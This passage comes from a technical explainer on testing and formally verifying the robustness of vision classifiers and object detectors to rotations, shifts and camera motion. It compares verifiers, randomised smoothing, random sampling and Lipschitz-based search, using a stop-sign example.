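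DeepG treats the rotation and the resampling as a single function. Other methods bound each operation separately and chain the bounds. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) points out that the resulting bounds are often too loose to be informative. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tightens DeepG's enclosure by replacing each straight line with several connected segments.

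### A slope limit derived from the image

The correction step is a Lipschitz search with a known constant, like the Piyavskii–Shubert method. Batten and colleagues search the brightness of a pixel as a function of the change, not the output of the network. The photograph and the rotation formula are both known, so they can derive the steepest possible slope. For each parameter κ_m, the limit is

L_m = largest value of |∂f/∂κ_m| over all points where f has a gradient

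where f is the amount by which the line overshoots the pixel's brightness. Bilinear sampling creates kinks in f whenever the sampling point moves into a new group of four pixels. Batten and colleagues compute the range of slopes within each group and use the steepest. Because f has kinks but no jumps, they can prove that this gives a valid Lipschitz constant.

They never need a Lipschitz constant for the network, which GeoRobust replaces with an observed slope. Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust's percentage scores with those of verification methods, but the scores measure different things because only the verifiers' scores count proofs.

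A derived constant can still be wrong if the derivation or the code contains an error. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, reimplemented the program by Batten and colleagues and added parameter values that it had omitted in its search for the steepest slope. Their April 2026 list of corrections also includes a missing term in the constant. Omissions like these can make the limit too low and the resulting proof invalid, so a safety case that cites a proof should state which version of the verifier produced it.

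### From pixels to a proof about the network

The verifier then passes the lines through the network layer by layer. It handles weighted sums exactly, because a weighted sum of pixels that lie between lines also lies between lines. It has to approximate activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input to a ReLU can be anything from −1 to 3, the verifier might cap its output with a straight line that rises from 0 to 3 over that interval. For an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the line allows 0.75. This slack accumulates from layer to layer.

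The verifier produces a lower bound on the margin loss that holds for every change in the range. If the bound is above zero, the model is provably robust on that photograph. If not, some verifiers split the problem into cases and try again until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

Batten and colleagues tested their method on 50 handwritten digits from MNIST, with a limit of 30 minutes per digit. The table shows results for bounds with two segments. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

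| Network | Allowed change | Proved robust | Counterexample reported | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fully connected layers | Rotation, 5 degrees | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| 6 fully connected layers | Rotation, 15 degrees | 2% | 32% | 66% |
| 2 convolutional layers | Rotation, 10 degrees | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 2 convolutional layers | Scaling, factor 1.3 | 10% | 4% | 86% |

With straight lines, the same verifier proved the convolutional network robust to a 10-degree rotation on only 20% of the digits, compared with 48% with bent lines. The network was identical, so the improvement came entirely from the better enclosure. A low certified share can therefore result from either a loose method or a fragile model.

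The reported counterexamples also need checking. For the two-layer network under shearing, which slants the image, the verifier reported counterexamples for 80% of the 50 digits with straight lines and 74% with bent ones, and proved the rest robust. At least three digits therefore had a counterexample with straight lines and a proof of robustness with bent ones, for the same range of shears. Those counterexamples were probably images that fell inside the looser enclosure but that no shear can produce. A tester can check this by shearing the original image and querying the network, as a falsification search does.

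The same methods can show that a real counterexample belongs to a range of failures. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that every transformation in a range fools the network. For someone worried about a bent bracket, a proof that the network fails at every angle from 1.2 to 1.5 degrees is more useful than a single failure at 1.37 degrees.

### Smaller pieces and larger networks

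Verifiers can also divide the parameter range and prove each piece separately. Short pieces help because a pixel's brightness changes almost linearly over a small enough angle. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of the digits with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces. The 98% included every digit that the network classified correctly without rotation.

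Their program, Super-DeepG, makes such fine division practical by processing all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor. It took 0.40 seconds per digit, compared with 211 for DeepG, but DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so part of the 526-fold speedup comes from the hardware. Super-DeepG also handled TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, divided into pieces of 0.02 degrees, it certified 18 of 100 photographs in 3.7 seconds each, using a network not specially trained for such changes.

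In these results, only one parameter varies. For the stop-sign claim, pieces of 0.02 degrees would divide the rotation range into 200 parts. If the two shifts and the scale factor also needed 200 parts each, there would be 1.6 billion combinations. At Super-DeepG's speed on TinyImageNet, checking them all for one photograph would take about 140 days. The computation needed for a proof therefore grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does for DIRECT, though larger pieces may be enough for a model with wide margins.

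Developers can also train networks to make proofs easier. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier that runs 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They also report the first proof of geometric robustness for a neural network in autonomous driving. Accuracy remains low on harder images. When Cohen and colleagues evaluated a TinyImageNet network trained this way, it classified 26% of unaltered images correctly, and they could certify 13% for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

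### Camera motion in front of a flat sign

Rotating, shifting and scaling a picture cannot reproduce every movement of a camera. When a camera turns sideways, for example, one side of a flat sign becomes slightly larger than the other. Durand and colleagues extend the method of Batten and colleagues to such changes of perspective. For a camera that turns by a yaw angle ψ, the pixel at horizontal position u in the new picture comes from position u₀ in the old one:

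u₀ = x_c + f × [f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ] / [f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ]

Here x_c is the centre of the picture and f is the focal length in pixels. The denominator is zero when ψ = arctan(f / (u − x_c)). At that angle, the pixel's line of sight is parallel to the old image plane, so u₀ jumps between positive and negative infinity and the formula has no Lipschitz constant. In the tests by Durand and colleagues, this happened only between 72 and 90 degrees. For a pixel at the edge of the example camera's picture, f is about 1,663 pixels and u − x_c is 960, so the critical angle is 60 degrees, far outside a 2-degree range.

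The formulas for other movements break down at different points. For a camera that moves vertically above a flat road, the formula breaks down when the camera reaches the road surface. For movement along the road, it breaks down at a distance that depends on the camera's height and on the pixel. A verifier has to confirm that the allowed range contains no such point before using the derived constant.

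Durand and colleagues used 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of cases they certified.

| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5 degrees | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5 degrees | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5 degrees | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
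| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The verifier could not certify any traffic-sign case for any of the six motions. It ran out of time on 178 cases, and verification took almost an hour and a half on average. Replacing the black filling at the image edges with mirrored pixels did not change the result.

The zero comes from one small network with an input of 30 by 30 pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists its ordinary accuracy as 81.54%. It is a binarised network, which saves memory by storing weights, intermediate values or both as only −1 or 1. If the intermediate values are binarised, the scores can jump as the image changes. Such jumps don't rule out a proof, but they are hard to enclose tightly between lines, which may have contributed to the zero.

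Durand and colleagues interpret the zero as further evidence that these networks lack robustness. They may be right, since the same networks also do badly in earlier tests with pixel noise. But an uncertified case is not necessarily a failure. The 178 timeouts are undecided, and in the other cases the verifier may have found a misclassified image that lies inside the enclosure but corresponds to no camera position. They do not report how many cases ended with an actual camera position at which the network fails. A few hundred queries per image at real positions would have given a lower bound on that number.

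For a wide CIFAR-10 network under pitch, they certified 5% of cases, and another 47% timed out. Even if every other verdict was right, the network could be robust in anywhere from 5% to 52% of cases.

The certified share also depends on the size of the range. On MNIST, the share under yaw was 68% for 2 degrees, 25% for 5 degrees and zero for 10 degrees. The published traffic-sign result is for 5 degrees, so it does not show how much could be proved within the 2 degrees of the stop-sign claim.

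The three translations are also a poor model of a car approaching a sign. Durand and colleagues treat sideways movement as a shear, which is correct for a flat surface on the ground, such as a road marking. But an upright sign facing the camera shifts sideways without slanting. The three rotations do not have this problem, because turning a camera on the spot has the same effect on the picture whatever the scene contains.

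Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible in a 32×32-pixel image. They certified 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

### How far proofs reach for detectors

The stop-sign claim concerns a detector, and Cohen and colleagues name detection as the next step for their method. The closest test in the 2026 verification competition uses a reduced version of the detector YOLOv2. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that this version takes an image of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each of 169 grid cells. A verification tool must prove that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence when limited noise alters the pixels. The test does not include rotation or scaling, and its requirement would allow any number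 of phantom objects. If the example camera's picture were shrunk to 52 pixels wide, a stop sign 60 m away would be about half a pixel wide.

The number of pixels altered is an obstacle to proof, as is the number of weights. The competition also includes VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks alter only one pixel. A rotation of 2 degrees can alter almost every pixel at once.

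*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that existing verification of object detectors covers only local robustness, meaning robustness to small changes in a given image. Its method estimates a camera's position and orientation, and the paper claims guarantees over all six dimensions of camera movement.

Another approach is to limit a detector's Lipschitz constant by design. *LipSSD* (2026) does this for SSD, an established detector. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, the ordinary detector scored 79.8% and the constrained one 76.8%. When an attacker with access to the weights altered the pixels to displace the boxes, the ordinary detector's score fell to 27.5% and the constrained one's to 70.4%. These results show resistance only to particular attacks on pixel values. According to *LipSSD*, nobody has yet used such constraints to certify an object detector.

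A proof also requires the weights, and it applies only to the network file that the verifier reads. Many verifiers model the network as if it computed with unlimited precision. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to the decision boundary can change depending on how the computer does the arithmetic. If the vehicle runs a compressed version of the network on a specialized chip, the manufacturer needs a further argument that the proof applies to that version.

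### Smoothing: a guarantee for a vote

Randomised smoothing does not need access to the network's weights. It applies many random changes to the image, queries the network on each version, and outputs the most frequent class instead of the network's single answer. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), a 2021 method, uses the kind of change that the claim is about, such as random shifts.

Suppose the random shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "stop sign" for a share p of them. A misaligned camera then moves the whole picture by δ. The random shifts now centre on δ instead of zero, but for small δ the two bell curves overlap so much that the vote cannot change completely. In the worst case, the share of votes for "stop sign" falls to

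Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. "Stop sign" keeps its majority as long as

δ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Let σ be 1.5% of the image width, and suppose all of 1,000 random shifts give "stop sign". With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.993, and the formula certifies every horizontal shift of up to 3.7%. That covers the 3% in the stop-sign claim. If 100 shifts all gave "stop sign", the limit would be about 2.2%, and with 10,000 it would be 4.8%.

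This certificate covers the worst shift in the range and makes no assumption about how smoothly the network responds. But it applies only to the vote. The network could fail at a shift of exactly 1.2% while the vote at that shift still succeeds, so the certificate does not apply to a vehicle that runs the network once per image. A vehicle that takes a vote of 1,000 runs on each image at 30 frames a second needs 30,000 network runs a second. Detectors need a similar amount of computation. *LipSSD* gives a figure of 2,000 runs per detection for median smoothing, which extends the idea to bounding boxes.

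The formula also assumes that changes add up, so a 1% shift followed by a 2% shift equals a 3% shift. Software rotations do not quite add up this way, because resampling an image twice blurs it more than resampling it once. For rotation and scaling, TSS therefore tests closely spaced values and calculates a limit on the resampling error between them. Camera-motion smoothing applies random movements to the camera instead of the picture. Durand and colleagues note that it requires a point cloud, a three-dimensional record of the scene, which an ordinary test photograph does not provide.

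### What 3,000 random draws establish

Plain random sampling leaves the model unchanged. If the model fails on a share q of the parameter range, n independent random draws all pass with probability

(1 − q)^n

For n = 3,000, this probability is 5% when q is 0.1%. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 draws can therefore state with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 0.1% of the range for that photograph. If three of the 3,000 draws fail, the limit rises to about 0.26%. By the same formula, 150 draws have about a 95% chance of hitting a failing region that fills 2% of the range.

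The bound holds however abruptly the output jumps, and it does not depend on the number of parameters. The tester needs only a pass or a fail for each draw, so an interface that returns only final boxes is enough.

Three thousand queries chosen by DIRECT give no such bound. Suppose a model's margin loss is 0.8 everywhere in the stop-sign range except at rotations between 1.4 and 1.7 degrees, where the model fails. This band fills 7.5% of the range. While every query returns the same loss, DIRECT keeps dividing the largest boxes. Cutting every box twice along each of the four parameters takes 6,561 queries, so the first 3,000 use at most nine different angles. The two closest to the band are 1.33 and 1.78 degrees, so every query passes. Forty random draws would have a 96% chance of finding the failure.

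DIRECT does better than random sampling when the loss declines gradually towards a failure, because its queries then concentrate in regions that random draws rarely reach. A tester can use both methods by fixing the number of random draws in advance and keeping their results separate from the search results. With 3,000 queries in total, the tester can use 1,500 for random draws, which still bound the failing share at 0.2% if they all pass, and the other 1,500 to search for the worst case.

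The bound limits the share of the range where the model fails, so it allows some failures. A failure region that fills 0.01% of the range has about a 74% chance of containing none of 3,000 draws, and a bracket bent to an angle inside that region could make the model miss the same sign every time. The share also depends on how the tester draws the changes. Uniform draws make a tilt of 1.9 degrees as likely as one of 0.1 degrees. If the manufacturer has measured how far brackets tilt in service, the tester can draw from those measurements instead and bound the probability of failure in service, at least for tilt.

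If a tester calculates a separate 95% bound for each of 1,000 photographs, up to about 50 of the bounds could be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, the tester needs about 9,900 passing draws per photograph. The tester can use fewer draws by drawing a new photograph with each new change. Three thousand passes then bound the average failure rate over the population that supplied the photographs, but not the failure rate for any particular sign.

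### What each method allows a tester to claim

The last column of the table gives the strongest sentence that a successful result supports for a single photograph of a stop sign.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Model size reached | Sentence the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification, failure found | Queries | The label and the test software are correct | Large ImageNet classifiers, six-camera detectors | "The model fails under this change." |
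| Falsification, no failure found | Queries | None | Same | "This search found no failure in 3,000 queries." |
| Listing every distinct image (VeriVis) | Queries | Nearest-pixel rounding | ImageNet classifiers, one parameter at a time | "The model passes for every rotation in the range that this software can produce." |
| Linear pixel bounds (DeepG, Batten and colleagues, Super-DeepG) | Weights | The derived slope limit and the verifier are correct | Classifiers for images up to 64 by 64 pixels | "The network classifies the photograph correctly under every change in the range." |
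| Perspective bounds (Durand and colleagues) | Weights | As above; for translations, also a flat object | Small classifiers; no traffic-sign case certified | "The network classifies the object correctly for every camera position in the range." |
| Randomised smoothing | Queries | The vehicle runs the vote, and the random changes follow the stated distribution | Any model the tester can query thousands of times per image | "With 99.9% confidence, the vote is correct under every change in the certified range." |
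| Random sampling | Queries | Independent draws from a stated distribution | Any model the tester can query | "With 95% confidence, the model fails on at most 0.1% of the range." |

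## How smoothly perception models respond to small changes

Random sampling gives valid bounds even when a model's output changes abruptly. DIRECT and the methods built on it use each query as information about nearby points, so they need similar changes to the input to produce similar outputs.

### Three degrees of smoothness

A function is continuous if its output changes by as little as you like when the change in input is small enough. It is Lipschitz if a single constant K limits its slope everywhere. The square root is continuous but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near zero. Continuity is enough to guarantee that a search eventually converges, but the number of queries it needs depends on K.

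If every query in the rotation range of the stop-sign claim returns a margin loss of 0.5, each query rules out failures within 0.5/K degrees on either side.

| Slope limit K | Width that one query clears | Queries needed for −2 to 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per degree | 2 degrees | 2 |
| 50 per degree | 0.02 degrees | 200 |
| 5,000 per degree | 0.0002 degrees | 20,000 |

All three functions are Lipschitz, but only the first is easy to search. We therefore learn little about how hard a network is to search from a proof that it is Lipschitz, unless we also have a value for the Lipschitz constant K.

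### What one pixel can change

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure how convolutional networks respond to a one-pixel shift. In one test, they cut a square out of each photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.

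VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 changed their top answer on 5% to 14% of the photographs with the moving square, and on 11% to 29% with the black background. Azulay and Weiss did not search for a harmful shift. They also tried filling the background with colours from the photograph instead of black. With the moving square, two trained copies of ResNet50 from different software libraries changed their top answer on 6% and 14% of the photographs, so a supplier can't rely on results for another copy of the same design.

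A changed answer alone does not prove a steep slope, because the margin loss may have moved only from 0.01 to −0.01. Azulay and Weiss therefore also measured the probability of the original top class. It changed by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, and in some examples it fell sharply. In an image 224 pixels wide, the shifts in the stop-sign claim span about 13 pixels. If a one-pixel shift changed the margin loss from 0.8 to −0.8, K would be at least 21 for that range, close to the 20 assumed earlier for a search that needed 10^8 iterations with four parameters.

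The cause is subsampling. Many layers keep only every second position of their output to save computation. Suppose a layer responds strongly only when the corner of a sign lies exactly under its filter. If the next layer receives only the even positions, it detects a corner at position 40 but misses one at position 41. Signal engineers call this aliasing, which occurs when detail is finer than the sampling grid and the result therefore depends on where the grid falls.

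Sensitivity to small shifts grows with network depth. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time in early layers, and more often in deeper ones. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a total factor of 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. They cite Zhang (2019), who confirmed that networks give the same answer when the shift is an exact multiple of the subsampling factor. Zhang proposed blurring each layer's output before subsampling to remove fine detail. Azulay and Weiss consider this a partial solution at best, because later nonlinear steps create new fine detail.

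### Newer networks and vision transformers

Shifman and Weiss repeated such measurements on newer models, using 1,000 ImageNet images and shifts that bring new scenery into the frame. The table shows how often the predicted class changed. Shifts of five and nine pixels are 2.2% and 4% of the image width, below and above the 3% in the stop-sign claim.

| Model | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 5 pixels | Worst shift, 9 pixels |
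|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 25.9% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 2.1% | 5.7% | 12.4% | 14.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 30.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| AFC, an anti-aliased network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 8.9% | 12.3% |

In every model except AFC, a one-pixel shift produces more than a third of the prediction changes that a nine-pixel shift produces. Predictions can therefore change abruptly from one pixel to the next, so a search has to sample shifts in steps of one pixel or less. OpenCLIP's figures need some caution because Shifman and Weiss took its class from a vote among the most similar known images, and the result of such a vote can change abruptly even when the model's output changes smoothly.

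Their remedy makes a model more robust without making it smoother. It scores every possible crop of the picture with a fixed formula and sends only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a shift of a whole pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. For DINOv2, this reduced class changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. But the output is now constant over many shifts and jumps when a different crop scores highest, so a search guided by slopes would have no slope to follow.

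The vision transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* is both robust and smooth. In a standard vision transformer, shifting the image changes what each patch contains, which changes the attention weights. The redesigned model uses a form of attention that responds consistently to shifts, and it filters out fine detail at each nonlinear step. After a random half-pixel shift, the prediction stayed the same on 89.8% of images for the small standard model and 99.4% for the redesigned one. Training the redesigned model took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the standard one, which may be why such designs are rare.

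The way software produces a shift also matters. The original ViT did worst of the models tested when new scenery entered the frame, but it did better than Swin and XCiT, two later transformers, under fractional shifts with bilinear sampling. GeoRobust also uses bilinear sampling, and its benchmark left 21.4% of photographs undecided for Swin and 19.8% for XCiT, compared with 7.0% for the ViT with 16-pixel patches. The two experiments used different ranges, but both are consistent with Swin and XCiT responding more steeply than the ViT to resampled images.

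### Why attention has no global slope limit

Wang and colleagues rely on published proofs that vision transformers are Lipschitz. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard attention layer is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

An attention layer represents each image patch by a list of numbers and replaces it with a weighted average over all patches. Patches whose lists have a large dot product with the current one receive more weight. In the simplest case, each patch i has a single number x_i, and its new value is

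f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij = exp(a x_i x_j) / Σ_k exp(a x_i x_k)

where a is a learned number. If x_i is zero, all N patches receive equal weight. Kim and colleagues show that the slope of f_i with respect to x_i at that point is

a × (variance of all the x values) + 1/N

If three patches have values 0, s and −s, and a is 1, the slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, raising the first patch's value from 0 to 0.01 moves that patch's output from 0 to 57.5. This happens because the weight on the 100 patch rises from 33% to 67%, while the weight on the −100 patch falls from 33% to 9%. Since the variance can grow without limit, no single K covers all inputs.

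The usual reply is that real inputs are bounded. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a smooth function on a bounded, closed range always has a Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that the constant depends on the size of the range. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the restriction to bounded inputs insignificant in practice. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes standard attention as Lipschitz locally but not globally. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021), which Wang and colleagues cite for one of their proofs, also requires bounded inputs, so it supports GeoRobust's convergence for ordinary images, but it doesn't provide a K small enough to plan a search.

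### A constant that may be too large to use

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, studied how large the constant can get. They point out that transformers rescale the numbers before each attention layer, so these stay within a radius R set by the network's own weights. Within that radius, the constant of one attention layer is at most

C × √n

where n is the number of patches and C depends on the weights and on R. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches has 196 of them, so √n is 14. A camera picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 8,100, so √n is 90. In two language models, BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues found slower growth on ordinary text, in proportion to the fourth root of n, but they could construct inputs that reached the faster rate. They did not test vision models.

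The rescaling step can also be steep, because it divides by the spread of the numbers in a patch, which is close to zero for a uniform patch such as clear sky. Software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but the slope can still reach about 1/√ε, or 1,000 if ε is one millionth.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the output of the softmax, the step in the layer that turns scores into weights, never changes by more than half as much as its input. Measurements on three sizes of ViT stayed below that limit. But the slope limits of the dot products before the softmax and the averaging after it depend on the size of the inputs. The slope limits of successive layers also multiply, so if each of 24 layers can amplify a change tenfold, the limit for the whole network is 10^24.

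*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters under a guaranteed slope limit, calculated by multiplying the limits of the layers. With a limit below 10, the model predicted 21% of the text correctly. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, the limit had to rise to 10^264. The model's true constant may be far smaller, since multiplying the limits assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can. But a search that used 10^264 as its K could rule out failures only at the points it had queried.

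For vision transformers, *LipShiFT* (2025) identifies only one earlier work that reports an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of a whole model. A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only images close to a given photograph, is usually much more useful. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing it exactly is intractable, so researchers calculate upper limits from the model's weights. A tester with only query access would have to get such a limit from the supplier.

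### Where a detector's output jumps

In a detector, even a perfectly smooth network feeds into steps that are not smooth. For example, the score for "stop sign" might fall by 0.2 per degree of rotation, while the software reports only boxes with a score of at least 0.5.

| Rotation | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.701 | 0.201 | Stop sign |
| 1.000 degrees | 0.501 | 0.001 | Stop sign |
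| 1.004 degrees | 0.5002 | 0.0002 | Stop sign |
| 1.006 degrees | 0.4998 | −0.0002 | Nothing |
| 1.010 degrees | 0.499 | −0.001 | Nothing |

Between 1.000 and 1.010 degrees, the score falls from 0.501 to 0.499 and the model stops detecting the sign. If the tester records a detection as 1 and a miss as 0, the observed slope between these two angles is 100 per degree. Between 1.004 and 1.006 degrees it is 500, and it keeps growing as the two angles get closer. The score's slope stays at 0.2 per degree throughout.

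Some detectors keep only a fixed number of boxes, such as the 300 with the highest scores. On a crowded street, a weakly detected sign can drop from 300th to 301st place because another object's score rose slightly. The sign then disappears from the output even though its own score has not changed.

Software that removes duplicate detections compares boxes in pairs and deletes the lower-scoring box if the two overlap by more than a limit, such as an intersection over union of 0.5. Suppose a detector draws two boxes around a sign 60 m away, each 21 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 6 pixels. Their overlap is 0.56, so the software keeps only one. If their scores change from 0.701 and 0.699 to 0.699 and 0.701, it keeps the other box instead, and the reported position jumps by 6 pixels. The same rule can delete the box around a real object. If one pedestrian walks partly behind another and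 the overlap of their boxes rises from 0.499 to 0.501, the detector reports one person instead of two, however confident it was about both.

Trackers add jumps in the time at which an object is reported. For example, a tracker might report an object only after three consecutive detections. If the detector finds a sign in two frames, misses it in the third and then finds it again, the tracker reports it three frames late. At 30 frames a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in that time. A tracker can also hide a jump in the detector's output by keeping an established object through a missed frame. In both cases the tracker's output depends on earlier images, so a tester has to reset the tracker or replay the same sequence before every query.

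Chips that compute with 8-bit numbers round the network's intermediate values and often its scores. An 8-bit score between 0 and 1 has 256 possible values, about 0.004 apart, so 0.501 becomes 0.502 and 0.499 becomes 0.498. As the input changes gradually, the rounded score stays constant and then jumps to another of these values.

A search can tolerate jumps this small. If the rounded score never differs from a smooth one by more than e, and the smooth one has a known slope limit K, a valid lower bound for a box of size σ with centre c is

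f(c) − K × σ − 2e

Rounding the final score changes it by only 0.004. Rounding inside the network can add up to a much larger change, and the chip's supplier would have to show how large. Crossing a threshold changes the output from 1 to 0, so an allowance for rounding error does not help there.

### Searching on scores instead of detections

With the scores in the example, a tester who queries the detector at 0 and 1 degrees gets 0.701 and 0.501, and can expect it to miss the sign near 1.005 degrees. If the interface reports only whether the detector found the sign, both queries return "yes" and don't show that a failure is close.

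The tester also needs a rule for choosing which score to follow, since a detector may produce thousands of candidate boxes. Taking the highest "stop sign" score among boxes that overlap the true sign by at least half creates another jump when a box crosses that limit. Multiplying each box's score by its overlap with the true sign and taking the largest product avoids this jump. The product only guides the search, so the tester still has to confirm every counterexample on the final output, because merging or tracking may change the result.

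A sealed device may never output these candidates. If it returns scores with its final boxes, the tester can watch a score fall towards 0.5 but sees nothing below that. If it returns boxes without scores, the tester can still follow their positions, as Wang and colleagues do with their capped distances. A contract could require a test mode with the threshold lowered to 0.01, which would let the tester see most of the decline without changing the network.

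### CLEVER and the staircase

When nobody can supply K, testers are tempted to estimate it from samples. A dispute in 2018 about a score called CLEVER tested this idea. CLEVER estimates how far an image can change before the model's answer does. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, give the formula as

safe distance = min(g(x₀) / L, R)

where g(x₀) is the margin over a competing class for the original image, L is the local Lipschitz constant and R is the radius within which CLEVER takes samples. With a margin of 0.5 and an L of 2, the safe distance would be 0.25, provided R is larger. To estimate L, CLEVER computes the gradient at many random points and fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to the steepest ones. The fit predicts how steep the function could be at points that CLEVER did not sample.

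Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, fragile network. The rounding hardly changes the network's outputs, but it makes the gradient zero everywhere except at the boundaries between levels, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER's estimate is then the same as for a constant function, so it rates the network as extremely robust.

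A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory excludes it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. For a function of a single input value, if the ramps fill one millionth of the range, 20,000 random samples have only a 2% chance of landing on any of them. A computer accepts only finitely many inputs, so some largest slope always exists, and ordinary 32-bit rounding produces jumps far smaller than a tester would care about. Goodfellow's further argument, that every non-constant function on a digital computer jumps because computers round, therefore goes too far for a practical test. His more important warning is that CLEVER can fail silently, because a tester cannot tell from a high score whether the model is robust or the estimate is wrong.

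Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER can handle a known rounding step by applying it to the image but computing the gradient as if the step left values unchanged. They tested this on a DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images. Against the strongest competing class, the average score was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 after they reduced colours to 3 bits, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. Neither change inflated the score, and all three averages were below 0.206, the average change that an actual attack needed.

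The reply works when the tester knows where the staircase is and can compute gradients through the rest of the network. The estimate is still not a bound, because individual images can score too high even when the average score is below the attack's average. Weng and colleagues also say they intended CLEVER for testers who know how the network processes its input. A tester limited to queries would have to compare outputs at nearby points, and a staircase makes those differences either zero or very large.

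GeoRobust's lower bound has the same problem. It uses the steepest slope between queried points, without even the statistical extrapolation that CLEVER adds, and the narrow dip described earlier exploits the same weakness as Goodfellow's ramps. Hidden staircases are also common in cars, which ordinarily use image compression and 8-bit chips. The problem is more severe on a device that reports only "found" or "not found". As long as every query returns 1, the largest observed slope is 0, so the estimated lower bound is 1 and GeoRobust counts every photograph for which it found no counterexample as verified.

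### Results that survive a jump

Counterexamples and the upper limit they place on a model's worst-case accuracy remain valid, but GeoRobust's "verified" percentages and the convergence rate in Theorem 1 may not.

Comparisons between models are less reliable when one model responds less smoothly to small changes than the other. A search that follows gradual changes in a model's output works worse on a jagged model than on a smooth one, so the jagged model may appear more robust only because the search found fewer of its failures. Testing both models on a fixed number of random inputs as well gives a comparison that doesn't depend on smoothness.

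Without a slope limit K, the tester also knows less about how wide a failure is. If the margin loss at 1.4 degrees is −0.1 and K is 0.5 per degree, the model must fail at every angle within 0.2 degrees of that point. If K is unknown, the model might fail only at a single angle that no bracket will ever match. The tester can check this by testing 100 random angles between 1.3 and 1.5 degrees. If the model fails at all of them, the tester can state with 95% confidence that it fails on at least 97% of that interval. A bent bracket could easily produce an angle in that range.

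## Tests with real cameras and real weather

Most of the tests described so far altered pictures that a camera had already taken. A bent bracket tilts the camera before it takes the picture, which can produce a different image from tilting the picture afterwards. The stop-sign claim is about cameras on cars, so a tester has to know how large these differences are.

### Turning the picture and turning the camera

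Rotating a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel image by 2 degrees in software leaves about 2% of the frame without data. A real camera that rolls by 2 degrees records new scenery in those areas. A tester can avoid the gap by starting from a larger image and cropping it after the rotation.

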